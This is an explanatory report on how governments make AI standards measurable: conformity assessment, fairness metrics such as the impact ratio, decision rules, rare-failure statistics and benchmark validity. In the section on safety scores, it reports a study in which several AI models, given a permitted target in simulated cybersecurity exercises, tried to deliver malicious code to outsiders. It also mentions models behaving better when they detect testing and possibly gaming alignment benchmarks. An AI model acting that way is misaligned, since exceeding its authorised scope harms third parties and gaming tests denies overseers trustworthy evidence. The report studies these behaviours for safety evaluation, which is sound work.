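# Government standards for safe and responsible AI: how they are made measurable and what they do to innovation

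## What is a measurable standard for AI, and who sets one?

A standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a document from a recognised body that sets out requirements or methods for building, testing or managing AI systems, for general and repeated use. It is measurable if two competent testers, working separately, can check the same system or company against it and get the same result within a stated margin. Governments in the UK, the European Union and the United States support work on such standards because buyers, regulators and the public can rarely inspect an AI system themselves and, without a standard, mostly have to rely on the developer's claims.

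A hospital deciding whether to buy software that reads chest X-rays may find an accuracy of 95% in the supplier's brochure. The buyers can do little with that number alone, because they do not know whose X-rays the supplier used, whether the software misses more disease in some groups of patients than in others, or how well it works on images from the hospital's older scanner. The hospital has to invent its own questions and judge the answers, and the next hospital has to do the same.

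In 2023, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 30440, a standard for AI in healthcare. The standard, *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023), covers clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work, ethics and fair outcomes across society. It grew out of earlier work at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital group. BSI's *Champion safety and ethics* explains that the existing literature lacked a healthcare standard that an auditor could check, so BSI convened a panel from industry, government and healthcare to write one. A hospital can now make certification to BS 30440 a condition of purchase. The supplier then has to produce evidence for each clause, which an outside auditor can check.

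### Laws, standards, benchmarks and certificates

A standard is usually defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies. A standard binds nobody by itself, unlike a law, which binds everyone within its reach and lets a regulator or court punish those who break it. OECD's *Reinforcing Regulatory Frameworks through Standards, Measurements and Assurance* notes that standards become compulsory when regulations require them. A contract can also make a standard binding between two parties, which is how BS 30440 would come to bind the X-ray supplier.

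Guidance offers advice and usually contains no pass-or-fail requirements. A well-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Guidance and standards overlap because standards bodies also publish documents that only advise.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark could be ten thousand X-rays with known diagnoses, with software scored by the share it gets right. A hospital could use it to compare two products, but somebody still has to decide what score is good enough for patients. A standard can settle that by naming a benchmark and a minimum score.

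A certificate is a statement that a particular product or organisation has met a particular standard. The process of showing this is called conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The type of assessment depends on who carries it out. It is first-party when the X-ray supplier tests its own software, and second-party when the hospital, which has an interest as a user, runs a trial before buying. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an internal audit by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the supplier controls the consultant.

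The UK government also uses a wider term, AI assurance, which its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. Developers, organisations that use AI and independent firms can all carry out assurance, and they may use criteria that no standards body has approved. A certificate of compliance with BS 30440 would be one form of assurance.

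### Processes, test methods and levels of performance

Standards differ in what they fix, and a buyer who overlooks the difference can put too much weight on a certificate.

Many standards set requirements for a supplier's processes, such as assigning responsibility for risks, keeping records, and reviewing and correcting errors. The broadest of these are management-system standards, and the best known in AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate to it is evidence that the X-ray company has orderly processes, but the hospital can't use it to find out how many tumours the software misses.

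Other standards specify a test method. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) gives examples such as ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a machine-learning system sorts cases into classes, and IEEE 3129, on testing the robustness of image-recognition services, meaning whether they keep working when their inputs change or someone tampers with them. If two suppliers follow the same method on the same kind of images, the hospital can compare their figures, but it still has no pass mark to judge them against.

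A performance standard supplies the pass mark. It states a result to achieve and lets the developer choose how. For the X-ray software, it might require the system to find at least 90 of every 100 cancers in a specified set of images while wrongly flagging no more than 10 of every 100 healthy patients (these figures are invented for illustration). This sort of requirement is the most useful to a buyer but the hardest to write, because somebody has to defend the numbers. One document can combine all three elements, and BS 30440 covers both the company's conduct and the product's performance.

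The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. According to ISO, the committee was created in 2017, and ISO's catalogue listed 43 of its published documents as of June 2026. Judging roughly by title, about 12 concern organisational processes, such as risk management, data governance and impact assessment, and about six concern measuring or testing. Most of the remaining 25 are vocabularies, overviews and reference architectures, including several on "big data" that have little to do with safety. Process standards therefore outnumber measurement standards by about two to one, but they are not the majority that people who follow the field often say they are.

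No title in the list includes a level that a system must reach. The scope statement for the committee's overview of trustworthiness, reproduced in iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, expressly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) quotes a similar finding from NIST that "relatively few" SC 42 projects have focused on measurement.

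There are exceptions outside the committee. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions a standard with test protocols and evidence thresholds for medical software that uses AI. SC 42 itself has more drafts or new projects on measurement, covering statistical tests of robustness, the evaluation of language systems, how to state the uncertainty of AI outputs, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Several of these are at an early stage.

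Larger catalogues show how much standards activity there is but are a poor guide to its content. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database* covers more than 500 published and draft documents, some only loosely about AI, such as one on communication networks for construction sites. BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee that follows the international and European work, listed 45 published items and 110 in progress in June 2026. Despite this volume, gaps that matter to the X-ray buyer remain. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) summarises a survey, conducted for a US standards partnership, that found standards missing, insufficient or fragmented on bias, on the origin and history of data, and on how people interpret and respond to AI output.

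### The chain behind a trustworthy test

Other industries back their standards with a chain of institutions that officials call the quality infrastructure. Shop scales are a simple example. According to the UK Government's *The UK's National Quality Infrastructure*, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the country's primary measurement standards. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, the national product regulator, holds secondary standards for mass, length and volume and supports the local officers who check weighing equipment. Shoppers can therefore rely on a scale without knowing that these bodies exist.

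The chain starts with a measurement institute, which specialises in metrology, the science of measurement. NPL has this role in the UK and NIST has it in the United States. Much of their work involves stating how uncertain a result is. If the X-ray supplier measured its 95% accuracy on 200 images, the margin of error from chance alone is about three percentage points either way. On 20,000 images, it is about 0.3 points. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL offers to contribute methods for uncertainty, reference data sets and tests for bias. It does not expect to carry out the continuing assessment of AI products, and it considers most measurement institutes short of expertise on the social effects of AI. It also notes that the physical measurement system is more than a century old, while the digital equivalent is not yet in place.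 The UK government has since chosen NPL to lead a new Centre for AI Measurement.

BSI is the UK's national standards body and represents the country in ISO and IEC, which write standards for worldwide use. CEN and CENELEC write standards for Europe. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is drafting standards that the European Commission requested to support the EU's AI Act.

Testing laboratories and certification bodies then apply the standards to actual products and companies. Many are private firms, and their customers are often the companies they assess, so an accreditation body checks their work. In the UK this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which, according to the AI Standards Hub, assesses organisations that test, inspect, calibrate and certify. Accreditation is separate from certification, so UKAS would confirm that the laboratory testing the X-ray software is competent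 and impartial, but would never approve the software itself.

The last link in the chain is a regulator, which monitors the market and can force a supplier to fix a product or pay a penalty. Two important organisations fit less neatly into this chain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models but has no regulatory powers. NIST works on measurement, but it also publishes guidance and coordinates its own and the wider federal contribution to AI standards.

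According to a UK Government policy paper, measurement and accredited assessment can give confidence where a standard has parameters that someone can verify. If a standard requires only that software be "appropriately robust", the laboratory has no procedure to run, and UKAS has little basis for judging the laboratory's competence.

### Why governments use standards

Legislators can require an AI system to be accurate, but they cannot easily specify how to test every kind of system or rewrite the test each time the technology changes. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out, for example, that the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying what that level is or how to determine it, and relies on standards for the technical detail. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a robustness requirement needs test suites,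 models of expected faults and acceptance criteria, and any statement of performance needs to include its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds. Where nobody yet knows the right threshold, the paper suggests that standards could require developers to release a system in stages and monitor it for early signs of harm.

Trade is another reason. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to accept international standards and each other's test results, so that companies need not repeat the same tests in every market. This could spare an AI supplier selling to hospitals in ten countries much duplicated work. Buyers' trust also matters, particularly for small organisations with no experts of their own to question a supplier.

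Despite these benefits, the OECD warns that standards can take several years to write and may then need rapid revision, and that businesses struggle to find their way through overlapping documents from public and private bodies. Lane notes that governments can also use technical standards to shut out foreign competitors. Some choices may never be standardised. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, the coming European standards are unlikely to give explicit guidance on the value judgements involved in evaluating a system, such as how many false alarms a hospital should accept to find one more cancer.

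Whether governments should build on standards for AI therefore depends on whether anyone can measure properties such as safety and fairness well enough for a pass mark to mean something, and whether requiring the measurement slows or stops useful work. The effect on useful work is harder to determine than confident supporters and critics suggest. Lane, writing for NIST in January 2026, found no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust.

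## How does safety or fairness become a number with a pass mark?

To turn a word such as "fair" into a pass mark, somebody has to name the property, define it for a particular use and population, choose a metric (the quantity to calculate), specify the test procedure, estimate the uncertainty of the result, set a threshold, and state a decision rule for turning an uncertain result into a pass or a fail. Specifying the procedure and estimating the uncertainty are mostly technical work. The other steps all involve value judgements, which data can inform but not settle, about which harms count, whom to protect and how much risk people should have to accept.

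Software that chooses applicants for interview from their CVs is a good example because the arithmetic is simple and US regulators have had a numerical threshold for hiring tests since 1978. The applicant numbers here are illustrative.

### From a word to a measurement

An employer who asks for a "fair" screening tool could mean that it finds the people who would do the job best, that it selects men and women at similar rates, or that it gives the same answer to two applicants with the same experience. A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. An employer who settles on similar selection rates has already made a contested value judgement.

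Applying the definition then requires a job, a pool of applicants and a list of groups to compare. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, specifies the groups in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). They do not cover age or disability, which fall under other laws, so a tool that rejected most applicants over 50 could satisfy them.

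In *Getting the Measure of AI*, Hoffmann, who heads data science and AI at NPL, describes firms that want to adopt AI but do not know which metrics to use. Hoffmann recommends judging a system by its intended purpose and by what happens if it fails, and measuring its real-world effects rather than the model alone. For the CV tool, this would mean checking the scores it gives and also counting who gets an interview after recruiters have acted on its ranking.

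A common metric for fairness in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to publish this ratio but sets no pass mark. The ratio is appealing partly because employers can calculate it from records they already have. The share of suitable applicants whom a hiring tool rejects might be closer to what people mean by unfairness, but employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

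The test procedure has to be specific enough that two testers get the same result from the same tool. It has to specify the period the data cover, the score at which the tool selects someone, how to treat applicants who did not state their ethnicity, and which stage of hiring to measure. Under the EEOC guidelines, agencies look first at the whole hiring process, and if the final outcome shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the separate stages. A screening tool that favours one group could therefore go unexamined if later interviews offset the imbalance.

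Shop scales have an extra safeguard because their measurements can be traced to national standards, and NPL proposes tracing the data and algorithms in an AI system in a similar way. But fairness has no reference object, so agreement between testers depends entirely on how well the procedure is written. Even a repeatable procedure may measure the wrong thing, which is a failure of construct validity.

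### A result exactly on the line

Suppose the tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 64 of 400 in group B. The selection rates are 20% and 16%, so the impact ratio is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80.

Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not if the ratio is above 0.80. The wording does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.80, which is the tool's result. One selection more or fewer in group B would change that result, since 63 selections give a ratio of 0.79 and 65 give 0.81.

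A different batch of applicants would have produced a different ratio by chance alone. The usual way to estimate the size of this variation is to take the natural logarithm of the ratio and calculate its standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a sample result and the true value:

√[(1 − 0.20)/200 + (1 − 0.16)/64] ≈ 0.131

Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 1.03. The data are consistent with a tool that treats group B much worse than the rule allows and with one that slightly favours group B, so we can't tell from this sample whether the tool passes.

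About three-quarters of the variance comes from group B, the smaller group, so collecting more applicants from group A would barely help. Ten times as many applicants in both groups, with the same selection rates, would narrow the interval to about 0.74 to 0.87, which still includes the threshold. A larger sample helps when a tool's true ratio is some distance from 0.80, but if the ratio is exactly 0.80, no realistic sample will give a clear answer.

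These intervals account only for chance variation. The main international guide on uncertainty in conformity decisions, OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), assumes that the tester has already corrected for known systematic errors. That is a strong assumption for hiring data. For example, a recruitment campaign aimed at one group can change who applies and so shift the ratio even if the tool stays the same.

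The EEOC guidelines allow for some of these problems. A ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants atypical. A ratio above 0.80 may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. In the example, a standard significance test shows that a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the groups' true rates were equal, so the result misses the conventional 5% cut-off. Agencies can also look at results over a longer period. If they find adverse impact, the employer normally has to validate the tool, for instance by showing that its scores predict job performance. The four-fifths line is therefore more like a trigger for further inquiry than a strict pass mark.

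The arithmetic does not make 0.80 the right figure, and the whole approach is now disputed in the United States. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact might apply to AI selection tools. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, later concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

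The EEOC itself plans to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the Act in place, including its provisions on disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it), and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce those provisions. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends them in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), arguing that they apply the right test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. The two sides disagree about how far unequal selection rates should count against an employer,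 and a more precise ratio would not resolve that disagreement.

### Guard bands and who bears the doubt

A laboratory that measures a ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.03, may still have to report "pass" or "fail". To do so it needs a decision rule, which the international standard for testing laboratories defines as a rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when stating whether something conforms.

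The simplest rule, which testers call simple acceptance, compares the measured figure with the threshold and ignores the uncertainty. Alternatively, the laboratory can apply a different limit from the one in the specification. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024), from a calibration company, calls the interval between the two limits the guard band. In guarded acceptance, the laboratory uses a stricter limit, so that only a clear pass counts as a pass. In guarded rejection, it uses a more lenient one, so that only a clear fail counts as a fail.

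The effect on the CV tool is large. The table assumes that group A's figures stay the same, counts exactly 0.80 as a pass, and sets both guard bands at 95% confidence.

| Decision rule | Fewest selections in group B (of 400) for a pass | Impact ratio at that point | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded rejection | 51 | 0.64 | Applicants in group B |
| Simple acceptance | 64 | 0.80 | Both, about equally |
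| Guarded acceptance | 78 | 0.98 | The supplier |

Each row uses the same metric, threshold and data, yet a tool that selects 70 people from group B would pass under two of the rules and fail under the third. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) describes the choice of rule as a balance between consumer's risk (accepting something that does not conform) and producer's risk (rejecting something that does). With samples of this size, guarded acceptance would fail a tool with equal selection rates about two times in five, while guarded rejection would pass a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 more than three times in four.

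Statisticians can calculate these error rates, but somebody has to decide which error is worse. Guarded acceptance seems reasonable for software that helps set radiotherapy doses, because wrongly passing it could kill patients. A regulator deciding whether to fine a supplier might prefer guarded rejection, much as a criminal court gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt.

Suppliers can reduce the burden of guarded acceptance by testing with more applicants. With ten times as many, the ratio needed for a pass falls from 0.98 to about 0.86, and a tool with equal selection rates would almost never fail. Large samples are easier to get for a company with millions of users than for a start-up with a few pilot customers, so the decision rule also affects who can enter the market.

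In practice, many laboratories ignore uncertainty when they decide whether something passes. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022) makes simple acceptance the testing company's default unless a standard or customer requires otherwise, and the company leaves the uncertainty out of its report. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. Ignoring uncertainty may hardly matter for a good voltmeter, because the uncertainty can be tiny compared with the permitted error. In the CV example, however, the guard band for a clear pass takes up most of the distance between the threshold and perfect equality. An AI standard that sets a threshold but no decision rule leaves much of the outcome to the laboratory or its customer.

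### Fairness metrics that cannot all agree

The impact ratio does not measure whether the tool's decisions were correct. Metrics that do measure this can contradict one another. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The tool's developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

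Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short equation that must hold for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high risk who go on to reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
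- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rated high risk.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend. An FNR of 0.2 means the tool correctly rates 400 of them as high risk. A PPV of 0.8 means those 400 are 80% of all high-risk ratings, so there are 500 such ratings and 100 of them are wrong. Those 100 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 0.20.

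A second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 0.25 and the same PPV and FNR. The tool correctly rates 200 of the 250 reoffenders as high risk. It makes 250 high-risk ratings, so the other 50 go to people who do not reoffend. There are 750 such people, which makes the FPR 0.067. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore three times as likely to be rated high risk in the first group as in the second, although the tool's high-risk ratings are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders. The tool would also fail a test of equal rates, because it rates 50% of the first group and 25% of the second as high risk.

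If two groups have different base rates and the tool makes mistakes, equalising their positive predictive values and false negative rates makes their false positive rates differ. A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting one of the other two measures differ. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, the measured reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the other two measures were equal, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

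Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. Calibration requires that among people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% in each group turn out to be positive cases. The second condition is that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative cases have the same average score in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The result does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges and recruiters as much as to software.

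The main reply is that the conflict is serious only where base rates differ substantially and prediction is poor. An approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' own theorem shows that the three conditions can nearly hold if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. If the base rates in the example were 25% and 24%, the false positive rates would be 6.7% and 6.3%, and any standard with a reasonable tolerance would pass the tool on both measures. This is a good answer for many products, but a weaker one for predictions of human behaviour, which are seldom close to perfect and often concern groups with very different recorded base rates.

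The base rates may also be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues measure reoffending by future arrests, because that is what the records contain. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, some of the gap in base rates comes from policing. A tool can then look equally reliable for both groups while repeating that difference.

A standard therefore has to choose a metric, and the best guide is how the tool will be used. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, false positives do the most obvious damage, so a standard could limit the gap in false positive rates between groups. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and there a false negative may be worse. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but are hard to justify for predicting reoffending. She also stresses that fairness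 is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool that meets a statistical criterion can still do unequal harm depending on how people use it.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

A tester can count interviews and arrests, but a serious failure, such as a medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose, may be so rare that it never appears in a test. The tester then has to work out how much a clean result proves.

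If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A system that fails each test with probability r passes all n with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

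A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester would need around 47,000 tests to support the same claim. Good systems can also fail the requirement. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, since a chatbot with a million conversations a day would fail in 100 of them.

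Independence is a much weaker assumption for AI tests than for a factory's tests of separate fuses, because test writers often produce large sets of questions by rewording a smaller number. If 30,000 questions consist of 300 basic questions with 100 versions of each, and the model gives essentially the same response to every version, the tester has only 300 independent results and a bound of 1 in 100. Partial similarity also reduces the effective number of tests, which survey statisticians estimate as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between results within a set. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to roughly 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 900.

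The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask and that whoever marks the answers notices every failure. If a company updates its model after the test, the updated model is, strictly speaking, a new system that hasn't passed any tests.

The 3/n rule is even less useful against people who want the system to fail, because they do not pick questions at random. They look for weak points, learn from each refusal and try again. Even an attacker who made only random attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting through in 10,000 automated attempts. Once somebody finds a reliable method, they can publish it, and the system may then fail nearly every time someone copies it. For deliberate misuse, a standard would do better to state how much skill, time and access the testers had when they failed to break the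 system. That result is useful evidence, but it cannot be converted into a failure rate.

### How older industries set acceptable risk

Older industries also had to decide how rare a disaster should be. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, uses different limits depending on who bears the risk. Its guidance suggests that the yearly risk of death should be no more than about 1 in 1,000 for workers in the most dangerous jobs and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have usually not agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. The regulator considers a risk below about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

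Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe instead started from the accident record when they set limits for the systems on large passenger aircraft. The record suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those caused by failures in aircraft systems. The regulators therefore allowed a new design a total of one system-caused accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different system failures on an aircraft could be catastrophic and divided the allowance equally among them, so each may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

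The one-in-a-billion figure therefore combines data with two judgements. Regulators decided that new aircraft should be at least as safe as existing ones, and they picked 100 as a convenient round number. They allow less serious failures to happen more often, but they do not permit any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

Engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of an aircraft's parts and from the use of backups, because confirming it by testing would take too long. By the 3/n rule, a test would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. In such a calculation, if two separate control channels each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and nothing causes them to fail together, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

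This method works poorly for software, because bugs do not appear at a steady rate, as wear in a bearing does, and two copies of the same program will usually fail on the same input. Aviation regulators therefore require stricter development and checking of software as the possible consequences of failure become worse, rather than asking manufacturers to prove a failure probability. The problem is harder for an AI model, because its developers did not write its behaviour line by line and cannot check it against a full specification.

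## Why do AI tests often fail to measure what they claim to?

Nobody can check an AI model against a full specification, so testers sample its behaviour and infer the rest. The inference goes wrong when the score depends on something other than the property being tested. For example, the test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A more basic problem is that the tasks may be a poor measure of the property.

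### The property and its stand-in

Safety is what social scientists call a construct, a property that can't be measured directly as height can. Testers have to choose tasks that seem to depend on safety and treat the score as a sign of it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two checks from psychology. Tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less well with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, two honesty tests that rank ten models in the same order pass the first check, but if a maths test also ranks the models in that order, the honesty tests may be measuring general ability instead.

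*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how carefully researchers build language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check reduced these to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its creators concluded.

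About 78% of the papers defined the property their benchmark claimed to measure. The reviewers judged almost half of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Terms from safety work, such as "harmlessness", were often contested. About 53% of the papers gave at least some evidence that the benchmark measured the property. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so readers of the rest often could not tell whether a difference between models was due to chance.

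Some tests fail because of how researchers pick the questions. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a model's score on them does not predict how well it will do with harder numbers.

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many that developers now use to make claims about safety. A paper can omit a definition and still contain a good test, but the buyer has no way to check.

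The review ends with eight recommendations for anyone who creates a benchmark:

- Define the property, and measure its parts separately.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Check for leaked questions and keep some questions private.
- Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
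- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the tasks measure the property.

A standards committee could turn most of these into clauses that an auditor can check, because they require documents and calculations. The last one is harder because an auditor can easily confirm that a justification exists, but needs expert knowledge of the subject to judge whether it is right.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

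Safety benchmarks can fail the check for discriminant validity. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models, and found that many safety scores correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety work, the practice named in the paper's title.

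The simplest model of the problem treats each benchmark score as a mixture:

score = λ × general ability + remainder

If the benchmark score and general ability are both standardised, λ is the correlation between them, and λ² is the share of the variation in scores between models that general ability accounts for. With λ = 0.9, that share is 81%, which leaves 19% for all differences in safety training and for chance.

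A score can be accurate despite a high correlation. A model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous medical advice, and a hospital would want to know that. The score then correctly describes the model, but it is poor evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything.

The 2024 result applies to the models and benchmarks of its time. More recent evidence suggests that capability can also move a safety score in the opposite direction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises for AISI, the UK government's testing body. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason it gave in its written reasoning. Anthropic, a US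 developer, makes the Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
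| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead with the misconduct. OpenAI's next two models in the table went ahead in 7% and 32% of runs. The test covered only eight models and one kind of misconduct, which is too little to confirm or overturn the 2024 finding. But the results show that a model could pass this test because it was unable to do harm as well as because it declined to.

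### Leaked questions and full marks

A benchmark becomes a much less reliable measure of a model's ability when its questions get into the training data, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It will score 70%, with 25 points from memory and 45 from solving 60% of the remaining questions.

The best-known case is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote roughly 1,000 new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the strongest models at the time dropped little. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, though they think contamination has probably helped raise scores over the years.

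Scores can rise even if no question leaks. Developers keep the techniques that improve results on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so their models get better at the benchmark faster than at the underlying skill. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees the same danger in companies' alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends. She finds it hard to tell whether training has improved the models' conduct or only taught them to game the tests.

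Once most models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show which model is better. If two models get 98% and 99% on 500 questions, one makes half as many mistakes as the other, but a gap of five questions could easily be chance. Errors in the answer key hardly matter when scores are around 60%, but near 100% they can affect as many questions as the gap between the models.

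Saturation is most a problem for thresholds meant to give early warning. Anthropic watches for signs that its models could automate much of AI research, because AI could then advance much faster. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for this ability have saturated. A full score shows that a model can do even the hardest task on the test, but not how much more it could do.

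METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced models, had access to extensive unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold works poorly as a measurable standard if informed reviewers can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

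### One model, many scores

A model's score depends partly on how the test is run. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, and a model that knows the answer can fail to produce that format. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in wording. In the original GSM8K tests, the model had a calculator, and a team that leaves it out may report a lower score even if its model reasons equally well.

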